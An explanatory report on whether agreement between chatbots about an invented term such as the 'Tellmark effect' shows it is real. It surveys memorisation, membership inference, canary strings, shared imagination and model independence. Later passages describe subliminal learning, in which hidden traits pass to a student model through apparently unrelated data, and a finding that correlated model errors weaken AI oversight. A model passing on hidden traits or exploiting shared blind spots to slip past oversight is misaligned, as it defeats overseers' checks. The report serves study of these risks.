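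The researchers took a random sample of the passages that the new models could still complete and searched the remaining data for each one. They found a near-duplicate every time, and found no passage that a model had completed by creative generalisation.

In a second experiment, they tried to teach models a text without showing it to them. They chose texts of about 1,000 characters that were too recent for the models to have learned, including part of a news article and a post about tokens. For each text, they made 2,000 damaged copies, none of which shared a long run of tokens with the original. Some copies contained short fragments surrounded by random tokens, some had many of their tokens replaced with random ones, and some had the case of random letters flipped. They then fine-tuned Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models on these copies.

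Replacing tokens hid the post from an n-gram search but did little to stop models from learning it. Even a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters reproduced the post word for word after training on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Models also learned the post well from copies with flipped letter case, sometimes within a few training steps, but they mostly failed to learn it from fragments of 25 tokens. Larger models generally did better, so a large commercial model may need even less to reconstruct a text.

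A long, exact completion is still strong evidence that the content was in the data in some form. In the retraining experiment, the completions came from near-copies or easy patterns, and in the second experiment, someone had to scatter the text through the data deliberately. But such a completion doesn't show that the exact text was there, or which document it came from. A chatbot that finished the Tellmark sentence word for word might have learned it from the misspelled handout or from a dozen partial quotations. If the chatbot failed to finish the sentence, that would show even less, because models can often confirm facts they cannot produce.

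### Membership inference

Membership inference is the attempt to determine from a model's behaviour alone whether a text was in its training data. A test scores each text and counts those above a threshold as members. Researchers usually report the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

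The simplest score is the text's log-likelihood, on the assumption that models assign higher probability to texts they trained on. As with the Zeigarnik effect, a text can score well because the model was exposed to it or because it is typical, and many tests try to correct for this. One called Zlib divides the text's negative log-likelihood by its compressed size, so that repetitive texts don't score well just for being repetitive.

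These scores require token probabilities, which commercial chatbots often withhold. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (Hallinan, Jung and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test, the N-Gram Coverage Attack, that needs only the model's replies. It gives the model the first half of a text and asks it to write the rest, 50 or 100 times. It measures how much of the real second half each attempt reproduces in matching runs of words, then combines the results, for example by taking the best match.

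On GPT-4, this test reached an AUC of 0.84 when the members were Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and the non-members were articles written after March 2024. But the two groups also differ in subject. GPT-4 was trained on many accounts of the events of 2015, so it could continue an old article better than a new one even if that article was not in its training data. Hallinan and colleagues therefore compared old and new versions of the same articles, and the AUC fell to 0.57. That comparison may be too hard, because two versions of an article often share wording, but the drop suggests that much of the first result came from the difference in subject.

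### Why comparing old with new texts misleads

Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) demonstrated this problem in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*. They tried to separate members from non-members in eight published datasets using only the texts, without the model. On a set of Wikipedia articles from before 2017 and after 2023, the best published test identified 43.2 per cent of the members while wrongly accepting 5 per cent of the non-members. At the same error rate, a rule based only on the dates mentioned in each article identified 52.3 per cent, and a simple classifier based on word counts identified 94.7 per cent.

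These methods never query the model, so they cannot reveal anything about its training data. If a membership test does worse than they do on the same texts, it too may be relying only on differences between the texts. Das and colleagues found such differences even when comparing physics and computing papers from one month with those from the next. Papers from March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, were about 25 times as likely as papers from February to contain "GPT-4" or a certain conference's file name.

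A tester could easily make the same mistake with the Tellmark effect by comparing it with terms coined last month. A chatbot might recognize it much better than those terms just because its name sounds like 1990s psychology, a style the chatbot had far more text to learn from. Foils need to match the term's apparent age as well as its subject.

### How well the tests do in fair comparisons

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CheckMIABench*, got matching sets of texts by using copies of the Pythia models saved partway through training. They counted the texts a model had processed before that point as members and the later ones as non-members. Because developers shuffle the training data, the two groups contain the same kinds of text, and text classifiers could not tell them apart. None of six membership tests did significantly better than chance on any of the five models, the largest of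 which had 2.8 billion parameters.

Shi and colleagues instead matched texts in OLMo 2's training data with texts outside it on quality, date and vocabulary. They tested 18 methods on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Two methods tied for the best AUC, 0.68, including Zlib, one of the oldest and simplest. Two methods that prompt the model averaged 0.49. Without the matching, AUCs moved by as much as 0.42 in either direction, so poorly matched texts can hide a real signal or create a false one.

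The results also varied greatly with the type of text. The better tests reached 0.90 on one set of purpose-built maths problems, but only 0.57 on mathematical pages from the web. How often each text occurred in the data did not explain the difference. Texts about psychological effects are probably more like the web pages, though nobody has tested them separately.

The results may be weak partly because most of these tests lack good reference models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, addressed this by training more than 4,000 models of up to a billion parameters on different random samples of text. They could then compare the model under test with models that had trained on a given text and models that had not, which is close to the ideal log-likelihood ratio. The test clearly beat chance,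 but its AUC stayed below 0.7 for models that had gone through their data once. When a small model went through half the data twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. A single exposure to a text seems to change a model too little for even this compute-heavy test to detect reliably.

| Comparison | Best AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, old articles against new ones (Hallinan and colleagues) | 0.84 |
| GPT-4, two versions of the same articles (Hallinan and colleagues) | 0.58 |
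| Pythia, texts before and after a point in training (Wang and colleagues) | 0.51 |
| OLMo 2, matched texts, averaged over types of text (Shi and colleagues) | 0.68 |
| Small models with many reference models, one pass (Hayes and colleagues) | 0.70 |

If the scores of members and non-members follow normal curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.68 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.66. Under this assumption, a threshold that wrongly accepts 5 per cent of non-members would correctly accept about 16 per cent of members. If 10 per cent of the tested texts were in the training data, a text that passed would have about a 27 per cent chance of being one of them. These tests used whole passages, which contain far more to measure than the two words "Tellmark effect", so membership inference is very unlikely to establish whether a chatbot trained on the term.

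### Marker strings

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by deciding in advance what goes into the data. A canary, or marker string, is an invented string added to a text to check later whether a model trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (2024) explains why the string has to be chosen at random. Suppose a website owner generates 1,000 random strings, publishes one at random and keeps the other 999 secret. If the choice didn't depend on the model and the model never trained on the published string, that string would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting the highest probability from the model. The secret strings work as foils because they differ from the published one only in being unpublished.

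A tester can also give the model the beginning of a marker and ask for the rest. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) recommends comparing how often a model reconstructs inserted markers and held-back ones. Neither method can help with the Tellmark effect itself, because nobody chose its name at random before the chatbots were trained.

The creators of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, put a long random code in its files so that developers could find the files and leave them out of training. According to *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro have all reproduced it. The code is too long and random to produce by chance, so the training data of all these models, which come from three companies, must have contained it. But the code also appears in other tests and in blog posts. A model that can reproduce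 it may therefore never have trained on BIG-bench itself, just as a model that recognizes the Tellmark effect may never have trained on the original study.

### Implanted facts

Researchers can also implant a fact by fine-tuning an open model on synthetic documents that state it. They then know for certain where the model learned that fact, and that the facts they left out have no source. Davidson and colleagues used this method for the invented cure Hoibalbali, and Khalifa and colleagues used it for fictitious people. A tester could fine-tune a model on articles that describe the "Corvane effect" but don't mention the "Ostrell effect". Comparing the model's answers about the two would show how learning from those articles affects its answers.

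Spiesberger and colleagues used the method to find out what a model learns from reworded text. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 on reworded versions of half the reasoning puzzles in a set, all written as stories, and tested it on the originals. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, which the model had not trained on in any form. Fine-tuning on texts that were merely similar to the puzzles barely helped. In a further experiment, only 4 in every 10,000 training items were reworded puzzles, the researchers' estimate of how common such rewordings are in real data. Accuracy on puzzles outside the training set still rose by 10 to 11 points.

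A model can do much better on an item because it trained on similar items. A chatbot that describes the Tellmark effect well may have learned how such descriptions usually go from reading about similar effects. Fine-tuning experiments may also exaggerate how well a model remembers a fact, because the fine-tuning documents come last in training and often repeat the fact many times.

### Telling recall from confabulation

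A tester who can neither search the training data nor plant anything in it must rely on the model's replies. Several features of a reply are evidence for or against recall, although no experiment described here has tested them together.

The best place to start is a specific detail in the chatbot's answer that neither the question nor the name suggests. For example, the chatbot might say that the first study of the Tellmark effect involved 212 shoppers in Leeds. The detail also has to be checkable, because models can be just as precise about invented terms.

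A recalled detail should also tend to recur when the tester asks again in new conversations. If the chatbot gives 212 shoppers in most replies, the figure is worth investigating. It is probably making the number up if it gives a different one each time. Neither result is conclusive, though. Hallinan and colleagues found that their test improved as they sampled more replies, which suggests that a memorised text may appear in only a few of them. A model can also repeat an invented detail because it is the model's default answer, as with Qwen's many guesses of "apple" or the many chatbot stories with a hero called Elias. The tester should therefore ask the model about each foil equally often and check whether the same detail appears in those replies too.

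Small changes to the question help separate these cases. If the tester changes only the name, from "Tellmark" to "Corvane", a recalled detail should disappear. If the 212 shoppers turn up again, they come from the pattern of the question. If the tester keeps the name and rewords the question, a recalled detail should mostly survive, while an invented one is more likely to change with the wording. A misspelling such as "Telmark" is harder to interpret, because a model might silently correct it or fail to recognise the name at all.

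The strongest evidence is a source that exists and contains the detail. A real title is not enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, credited Andrej Karpathy with a well-known paper by other people. Someone has to open the marketing journal and check that it mentions the 212 shoppers. The source also has to predate the end of the chatbot's training data. If the only page about the Tellmark effect went online later, the chatbot cannot have learned the term from it, and whoever wrote the page may have got the explanation from a chatbot.

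## Experiments on agreement between models without a known source

Even if the owner of the note searches and finds no source for the Tellmark effect, two chatbots still gave much the same account of it. How much that agreement counts as evidence depends on how often models agree about things that certainly have no source. Researchers have tested this with concepts that a model makes up during the experiment. They have also compared what different models report about their own experience, where nobody knows the right answer.

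### Questions about made-up concepts

Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2024) reported the first study of this kind in *Shared Imagination*. One model invents a concept, writes a multiple-choice question about it as though it were real, and marks one of the four choices as correct. Another model then answers the question in a new conversation, with the choices in random order. No fact makes the marked choice correct, so a model that can only guess should pick it 25 per cent of the time.

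The model wrote two types of questions. It wrote direct questions straight away. For context questions, it first wrote a textbook-style paragraph explaining a concept it had invented, then a question that the paragraph answers. The answering model never saw the paragraph.

The study used 13 models from four families (GPT, Claude, Mistral and Llama 3). Each model wrote 20 direct questions and 20 context questions on each of 17 college subjects, from accounting to religion, which gave 8,840 questions. On average, the models picked the marked choice for 54 per cent of the direct questions and 86 per cent of the context questions. The best pairs of models reached 96 per cent. On direct questions, models mostly did best when they or a model from their own family had written the question. On context questions, a few strong models did slightly better than the rest, whichever model had written the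 question.

Some of these correct answers are lucky guesses. If a model guesses at random whenever it has no reason to pick the marked choice, then it has a reason on about 39 per cent of the direct questions ((0.54 − 0.25) / 0.75) and 81 per cent of the context questions.

The scores also leave out questions that a model declined to answer. Claude 3 Opus answered only 44 per cent of the direct questions. If it mostly declined the ones that were hardest to guess, its score is too high. Refusals can't explain the result for context questions, because almost every model answered nearly all of them, and even Claude 3 Opus answered 87 per cent.

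At these rates, models would often agree unanimously. If four models each pick the marked choice 86 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all four will pick it for about 55 per cent of the questions (0.86⁴ ≈ 0.55), compared with 0.4 per cent if they guessed at random. These models only had to choose from a list, whereas the two chatbots described the Tellmark effect in their own words. A tester who asks "Is the Tellmark effect about prices, loyalty, queues or packaging?" makes agreement much more likely than one who asks an open question.

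### A question about QuarkNodes

Llama 3 8B wrote one of the published context questions, about a property called the "Fractal Permeability of QuarkNodes" (FPQN). According to the question, FPQN describes the rate at which entangled particles exchange information, and a recent study found it directly proportional to the square of a particle's angular momentum. The question then asks whether FPQN is directly proportional to energy density, independent of it, inversely proportional to it, or inversely proportional to the square of energy density.

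The marked choice is "directly proportional", which another model might pick without any knowledge of QuarkNodes. The question has just used the same phrase about a different quantity. "Independent" would be a dull answer to a question about a relationship, and a rate of exchange that rises with energy sounds more natural than one that falls.

A direct question written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet shows how such reasoning can fail. The question is how "Quantum Resonance Voting" affected turnout in the 2028 US presidential election. The answer marked correct is that turnout rose dramatically because people could vote in several parallel universes at once. A sensible guesser might well prefer the choice that turnout rose but the system raised privacy concerns, because it sounds much more like a textbook.

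Some concepts in the study were also real. Another published example asks which element is most likely to undergo "quantum tunneling" to form a compound with a noble gas. Quantum tunnelling is a real process, so a model could use real knowledge of chemistry to answer.

### How far simple explanations get

Zhou and colleagues looked for simple rules that would find the marked choice as often as the models did.

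| Way of choosing | Direct questions | Context questions |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |
| Longest choice | Slightly above 25% | Over 50% for most question writers |
| Choice with the lowest perplexity | 32–34% | Roughly 50% |
| The 13 models, on average | 54% | 86% |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, so the choice with the lowest perplexity is the reply the model predicts best. Zhou and colleagues calculated it for each choice with four open models, showing each model the question without the list of choices. Picking the choice with the lowest perplexity beats random guessing but falls well short of the models' scores. The models may therefore benefit from comparing the choices with one another.

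Three researchers also guessed the answers to 340 questions. They did about as well as the perplexity rule and much worse than the models. They found clues in some questions. For example, in a question about a company with a high rate of "Flibulation", only the marked answer mentioned Flibulation. They also scored higher on context questions than on direct ones, although they couldn't tell which were which, so the context questions probably contain more clues. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that three AI researchers are a poor stand-in for people who know accounting or religion.

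The order of the choices had a smaller effect. When the researchers kept the original order, scores generally rose, by up to 10 points for models answering their own direct questions. But the main experiment randomized the order, so position can't explain its results.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that no single clue is enough and suspect that the models share more complex, hidden rules. However, they tested the clues separately, so the study does not show how much better a model would do by combining length, repeated words and a sense of what textbooks usually contain.

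When a model wrote five questions in a row, models also answered the later ones correctly more often than the earlier ones. They answered longer questions correctly more often than shorter ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest that as a model writes more, its text becomes more predictable, both to that model and to others, but they caution that these findings are only correlations.

Writing more text first helped much less with fiction. For questions about details of an imagined story, the average rose from 54 per cent when the model only imagined the story to 58 per cent when it wrote the story out first. In one question, about the message hidden in an antique locket, the marked choice is a secret code. Such details probably follow less closely from the question than a relationship between two physical quantities does.

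When asked directly whether an invented paragraph described a real concept, the models often answered no. They were less likely to reject the concept when the researchers offered "the concept does not exist" as a fifth answer choice. PhantomBench later found a similar gap between questions about whether a term exists and questions about what it means.

### Older models and newer ones

Zhou and colleagues also gave the questions to five models from before ChatGPT, including GPT-2 and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX. Most scored at or barely above chance. The base versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which had no training as assistants, did about as well as the chat versions. A small recent model could therefore do something that a larger old one could not, even without post-training. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the cause is the pre-training data, but they couldn't check because the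 data for many of these models are unpublished.

This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not give the older models ordinary multiple-choice questions with real answers as a control. GPT-NeoX may have failed because it was bad at choosing a letter from A to D, whatever the subject. Newer models also differ from older ones in more than their data. If the data are responsible, the reason may be that newer collections contain more quizzes and textbook-style explanations, or that they contain text written by earlier chatbots. The experiment does not distinguish between these possibilities.

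No one appears to have published a repeat of the study on models from 2025 or 2026, so the figures of 54 and 86 per cent come from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and others of about that age. The study included no Gemini model. Newer models still explain many of PhantomBench's invented terms and could agree about them too, but nobody knows how often they do. A repeat would be more informative if it included real questions and also asked for answers without a list of choices.

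### Reports of experience from three model families

A different experiment has drawn more public attention because the models appeared to agree about themselves. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted seven models to "focus on any focus itself" and to keep feeding their output back into their input. After each model replied, the researchers asked what the direct subjective experience was, if any. Another model then judged whether the answer reported an experience.

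In one control condition, the first prompt asked for a history of the Roman Empire, and in another it asked for ideas about consciousness. In a third, the researchers skipped the first prompt and asked only about experience. They ran 50 trials per model in each condition.

| Model | No first prompt | Roman history | Ideas about consciousness | "Focus on focus" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet (each) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
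| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 2% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 100% | 82% | 22% | 100% |

Claude Opus 4 is a clear exception. The judge counted all 50 of its replies without a first prompt as reports of experience. Yet the paper's sample replies from that condition express uncertainty, for example "I cannot identify a clear subjective experience", so the judge may have counted some hedged answers as reports.

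The models also used similar language. Berg and colleagues asked each model to describe its current state in exactly five adjectives, about 20 times per condition. They converted each list of adjectives into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and compared the embeddings by cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

A value of 1 means two embeddings point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.657 after the self-referential prompt, 0.628 after the history prompt, 0.603 with no first prompt and 0.587 after the prompt about consciousness.

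Berg and colleagues reason that GPT, Claude and Gemini learned from different data with different methods, so they should describe an unusual state in different ways. They take similar descriptions as evidence of a shared "attractor state", a stable condition that different models settle into under the same prompt. They argue that the convergence is hard to explain as role-play or ordinary confabulation, which leaves either real experience or a sophisticated simulation of it. They do not claim that the models are conscious.

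They also tested the role-play explanation in Llama 3.3 70B by steering features associated with deception and role-play. The model claimed to be conscious in 96 per cent of trials when they suppressed these features and in 16 per cent when they strengthened them. If the claims were role-play, one would expect suppressing the features to make them less frequent.

### What the similarity figures can support

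The average similarity for the self-referential prompt covers all 9,591 possible pairs among 139 lists of adjectives. Roughly one pair in seven consists of two lists from the same model. If the prompt made each model more consistent with itself, the average would rise even if different models had become no more alike.

This could explain the small gap of 0.029 between the self-referential prompt and the history prompt if lists from the same model were about 0.2 more similar to one another than they were after the history prompt, which is a lot but possible. To explain the gap of 0.070 between the self-referential prompt and the consciousness prompt, they would have to be about 0.5 more similar, which is hard to believe. So the models' descriptions probably did become more alike. But the published p-values, one of them below 10⁻³⁰⁰, greatly overstate the certainty because they treat thousands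 of pairs from seven models as independent observations.

The descriptions might also be alike because the models took adjectives from the prompt, which contains "self-referential", "focus", "present" and "disciplined". One of Gemini 2.5 Flash's lists was "Focused, Present, Recursive, Self-referential, Disciplined". Four of these came almost directly from the prompt, and "recursive" describes the feedback loop that the prompt asked for. The history prompt, which produced the highest similarity of the three controls, contains "informative", "history" and "disciplined", and Claude Opus 4's five adjectives in reply included "historical", "informative" and "disciplined". A fairer control would supply just as many adjectives about something other than the model.

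The prompt also discourages the usual denial of experience. It tells the model not to divert into "abstract, third-person explanations", which arguably include the statement that language models have no experiences. Berg and colleagues got high rates with five versions of the prompt, but all five include a similar instruction and none of the controls does. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of attending to attention from the effect of discouraging the denial.

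### Shared training as an explanation

Different companies' models may also have learned the same way of describing awareness. In *How I stopped being sure LLMs are just making up their internal experience* (2025), Kaj Sotala points out that descriptions of experience in the training data may already be alike, just as every model's data contain the same answer to 1 + 1. To Sotala, the models' replies sound like meditators' stereotypical descriptions of pure awareness, and they contain little detail beyond being aware of the present moment. Berg and colleagues say that the models might be drawing on human descriptions without internally representing doing so as role-play.

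Sotala offers another explanation for the steering result. A language model writes like a human by default, and a human who denied being conscious would usually be lying. A denial could therefore activate features associated with deception, whether or not the model is conscious.

Models' denials of consciousness also have a likely source. In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) traced statements about consciousness through the training of two sets of small open models, Pythia and OLMo 2. The standard denial was almost absent from the pre-training text but common in the sample dialogues used in post-training. Fine-tuning on those dialogues made the models speak as an AI by default, and a later stage of training suppressed other claims to experience. When Šekrst removed the formatting that marks speaker turns, the tuned models mostly behaved like base models again.

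Šekrst concludes that a trained denial is no better evidence about a model's inner states than a trained claim to have experiences. This bears on the controls in Berg's study, where GPT, Gemini and most of the Claude models also agreed, denying any experience in similar words. Few people would find that agreement mysterious. However, the models Šekrst measured had at most 1.4 billion parameters and may have been trained on different data from commercial chatbots.

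Two later studies used similar prompts with other models or methods. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models* (Kaiser and Enderby, 2026) asked open models 51 yes-or-no questions, such as whether they have subjective experiences. It recorded the probability of a yes with and without a self-referential prompt, and also asked the models the same questions about humans.

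| Model | Yes about itself, before and after the prompt | Yes about humans, before and after the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.05 → 0.31 | 0.96 → 0.68 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.22 → 0.45 | 0.96 → 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.09 → 0.16 | 0.87 → 0.85 |

As Berg and colleagues found, the prompt made the models more likely to attribute experience to themselves. But it also made Qwen and Llama less sure that humans have experience, so part of the change may be a general loss of confidence. Kaiser and Enderby add that most of the rise came from a few questions, such as whether the model can attend to its own mental states, which is close to what the prompt had just told it to do.

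Balani and Panda (2026), in *Self-Referential Induction Increases Response Instability Relative to Unresolvable and Verifiable Questions*, measured how consistently a Gemini model answers three kinds of questions. They asked four questions about experience after Berg's prompt, then four philosophical questions and four with checkable answers without the prompt. They collected 30 answers to each question in separate conversations and reduced each answer to its main claim. Instability, defined as 1 minus the average cosine similarity of these claims, was 0.343 for questions about experience, 0.192 for philosophical questions and 0.105 for checkable ones.

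Gemini's claims about its experience thus varied more between conversations than its claims about free will did. That fits poorly with the idea that models reliably report a single stable state, although a model could use the same few adjectives every time and still give different answers about whether it has experiences. The study covers only one model family. It also did not include the questions about experience without the prompt, so the extra variation might come from the topic as much as from the prompt.

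Claims of shared recognition are hard to test mainly because nobody can check these reports. When Lindsey injected the concept of bread into Claude, he knew the right answer. Berg's study has no known right answer, so similar answers could reflect a shared state, a shared prompt or shared training text. The evidence for a shared prompt or shared training text is more direct.

### Whether models organise concepts alike

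Models might also agree because they organize concepts internally in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) argues that the internal representations of AI models are becoming more alike as the models grow, and suggests that the models are approaching a shared statistical model of reality.

Researchers can compare two models by looking at how far apart each model places different inputs. They can't compare the activations number by number, because the lists may differ in length and order. For example, a vision model may place a photograph of a cat nearer to one of a dog than to one of a truck, and a language model may do the same with the captions. Huh and colleagues found that these distances are more similar between larger vision and language models, even though some of the vision models learned only from images.

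One way to score the similarity looks only at each item's nearest neighbours. If N(i) is the set of the k items nearest to item i in one model, and N′(i) is the same set in the other, then

neighbour overlap = average over all items of (number of items in both N(i) and N′(i)) / k

For unrelated models, the expected overlap is k / (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 1 per cent. Global measures compare the pattern of similarities among all the items. A common one is centred kernel alignment (CKA).

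Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways in which larger models can appear more alike than they are. The first comes from their longer lists of activations. CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated representations when these lists are long compared with the number of items. In EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), Brbić asks why a measure should find any similarity between two untrained models. The second comes from having more layers. Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which tends to be higher by chance when there are more comparisons. Two models with 4 layers each allow 16 comparisons, while two with 32 layers each allow 1,024.

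To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items so that the captions no longer matched the images, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best layers. Any similarity that remains after shuffling is an artefact. From many shuffles they took a threshold τ that such scores exceed only about 5 per cent of the time, and rescaled the real score s:

calibrated score = (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if s is below τ

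For example, a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.35 would give a calibrated score of only 0.08. The shuffled pairs serve the same purpose as foils.

Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images with matching text. Before calibration, a pair's CKA score rose with the language model's capability, with a correlation of 0.86. Calibration reduced this correlation to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart they are. The researchers call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and consider it a refinement of the original idea. It is a weaker claim, because models with the same overall arrangement must have the same neighbours, but the reverse need not hold.

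*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) objects that the local measure compares which items are related, while the global measures compare numerical distances. When the paper compares relationships at both scales, it finds global convergence too, and agreement weakens at both scales as the numbers have to match more closely. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that calibrating a maximum over layers can cause the loss of global convergence, so they consider the question open. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that similar internal structure does not by itself show that two models represent the same thing.

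Even the weaker hypothesis could explain why two chatbots describe an invented term in similar ways. If both place the "Tellmark effect" near brand recall and memory for prices, both will probably define it in those terms, whether or not either has read about it. But then they should also agree about the Corvane effect, based on that name's neighbours. Similar neighbours would not lead both models to mention the same 212 shoppers in Leeds. The studies of images and captions don't show how closely chatbots agree on the neighbours of an invented name, so that would need a separate test.

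### The same answer in different words

Models from different companies also remain easy to tell apart. In 2025, researchers trained a classifier to identify which of five chat models had written a text. It was right 97.1 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

This is consistent with the experiments on agreement. A classifier needs only a few reliable differences to tell models apart, such as favourite words or ways of opening a reply, and two models can differ in all of these while choosing the same answer about QuarkNodes. The claim that "the models respond in the same way" is therefore ambiguous, because models may agree on a choice or a general idea and still have recognisably different styles.

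A classifier could also provide a stricter test of Berg's finding if it were trained, separately for each condition, to identify which model wrote each list of adjectives. If it did well on the control lists but close to chance on those that followed the self-referential prompt, the models would have lost much of what normally distinguishes them in that task. Comparing lists with lists matters because five adjectives give a classifier much less information than a full reply.

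In the Tellmark case, the tester should therefore compare the wording of the two replies as well as their content. If both chatbots mention prices and brand names, they have agreed on something the name itself suggests. If both replies contain the same unusual sentence, coincidence is a poor explanation because the chatbots have different styles, and the tester should check whether both had web search turned on and copied the same page.

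## How independent model families are of one another

Two chatbots' answers are independent evidence only if the models reached them separately. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete, but their models may have been trained on the same texts, on one another's output or with similar methods. Any of these links could make two models agree about the Tellmark effect, whether or not the term is real.

### Links between the families

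The most basic link between model families is shared web text. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri note in *PhyloLM* (2024) that OPT, Pythia and Falcon-RW, open models from three organisations, each learned from a version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The training data of commercial models overlaps too, since models from three companies can reproduce the random code from BIG-bench. If such an archive included the lecture handout on the Tellmark effect, several families could recall it correctly, but their agreement would still come from one handout.

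Developers can also share post-training data. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the sample conversations it uses to train OLMo as an assistant, so other developers can use them to teach their models the same replies. It is unknown how many commercial chatbots overlap in this way, because their developers rarely publish such data.

A third link is distillation, training one model on another's output. In 2025, DeepSeek openly used output from its R1 model to train versions of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. It is unclear whether the resulting models belong to DeepSeek's family or to the Qwen and Llama families.

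Something similar can happen by accident, because people post chatbots' replies online and developers later train models on those pages. If the owner of the note posts the first chatbot's explanation on a forum, next year's models from every company may learn it.

Developers also use similar architectures and post-training methods, but the evidence that this makes models agree is indirect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, and a preliminary analysis suggested that an unusual architecture may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

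### Models that give another model's name

Some models say that another company made them. In 2026 a researcher asked 190 models short questions such as "Who are you?" in eight languages, with no system prompt to tell them their names. About 60 per cent of the models gave a wrong name at least once, but the median model did so in under 1 per cent of its answers. When Moonshot's Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95 per cent of the time. Perceptron Mk1 gave a wrong name in 88 per cent of its answers, but its wrong answers included more than a dozen names.

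Such answers show that a model has learned to associate assistants with a rival's name, but not whether it learned this from the rival's private output or from public web pages. Many people take them as a sign of distillation, and Kimi's consistency fits that explanation. But Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, has called itself ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. This is more likely to come from Chinese text about AI assistants, much of which mentions those names, than from distillation. Early rivals of ChatGPT may also have picked up its name from public text, since it was almost the only assistant that people had written about.

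The way a company runs a model can also affect its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names significantly more often through Google's cloud service than through Anthropic's own.

### Accusations of distillation

Direct accusations of distillation go back at least to January 2025, when OpenAI said it had some evidence against DeepSeek. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June 2026 it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of a larger campaign.

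That September, the NSA, CISA and FBI also reported in a joint advisory (2026) that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Later that month, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert, Tian Feng, as saying that distillation is common throughout the industry and that the accusations are meant to hold back Chinese competitors. Anthropic agrees that the technique is legitimate and says that leading developers routinely distil their own models, so the dispute is mainly about permission and scale.

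If the accusations are true, Claude and Kimi are not fully independent sources of evidence, but that would not mean Kimi learned about any particular term from Claude. The agencies say that DeepSeek's campaigns targeted reasoning and other specialised abilities, so they might never have included a question about an obscure psychological effect. A general habit, such as explaining an unfamiliar term instead of questioning it, could transfer more easily because it would appear in many replies.

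### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody could find by reading the training text. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In the main experiment, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues describe it in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a "teacher" model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed any reference to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of the same model, on the numbers. The student then preferred owls too. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect occurs reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and that researchers have also found it in a Qwen and a Gemma model.

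Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models that began training from different initial parameters. Their theory explains why a shared starting point would help. Under certain conditions, learning from the teacher's output moves the student's parameters in the same direction as the teacher's. Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns a similar vector. Adding OLMo 3's own vector to its activations made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen 2.5, which suggests that the hidden signal is largely specific to one model.

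A student model can pick up a teacher model's preference without sharing its base model, though sharing one helps a great deal. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained thousands of students on numbers generated by teachers that preferred a particular animal. They counted a run as a success if the student gave that animal a higher probability than any control student did.

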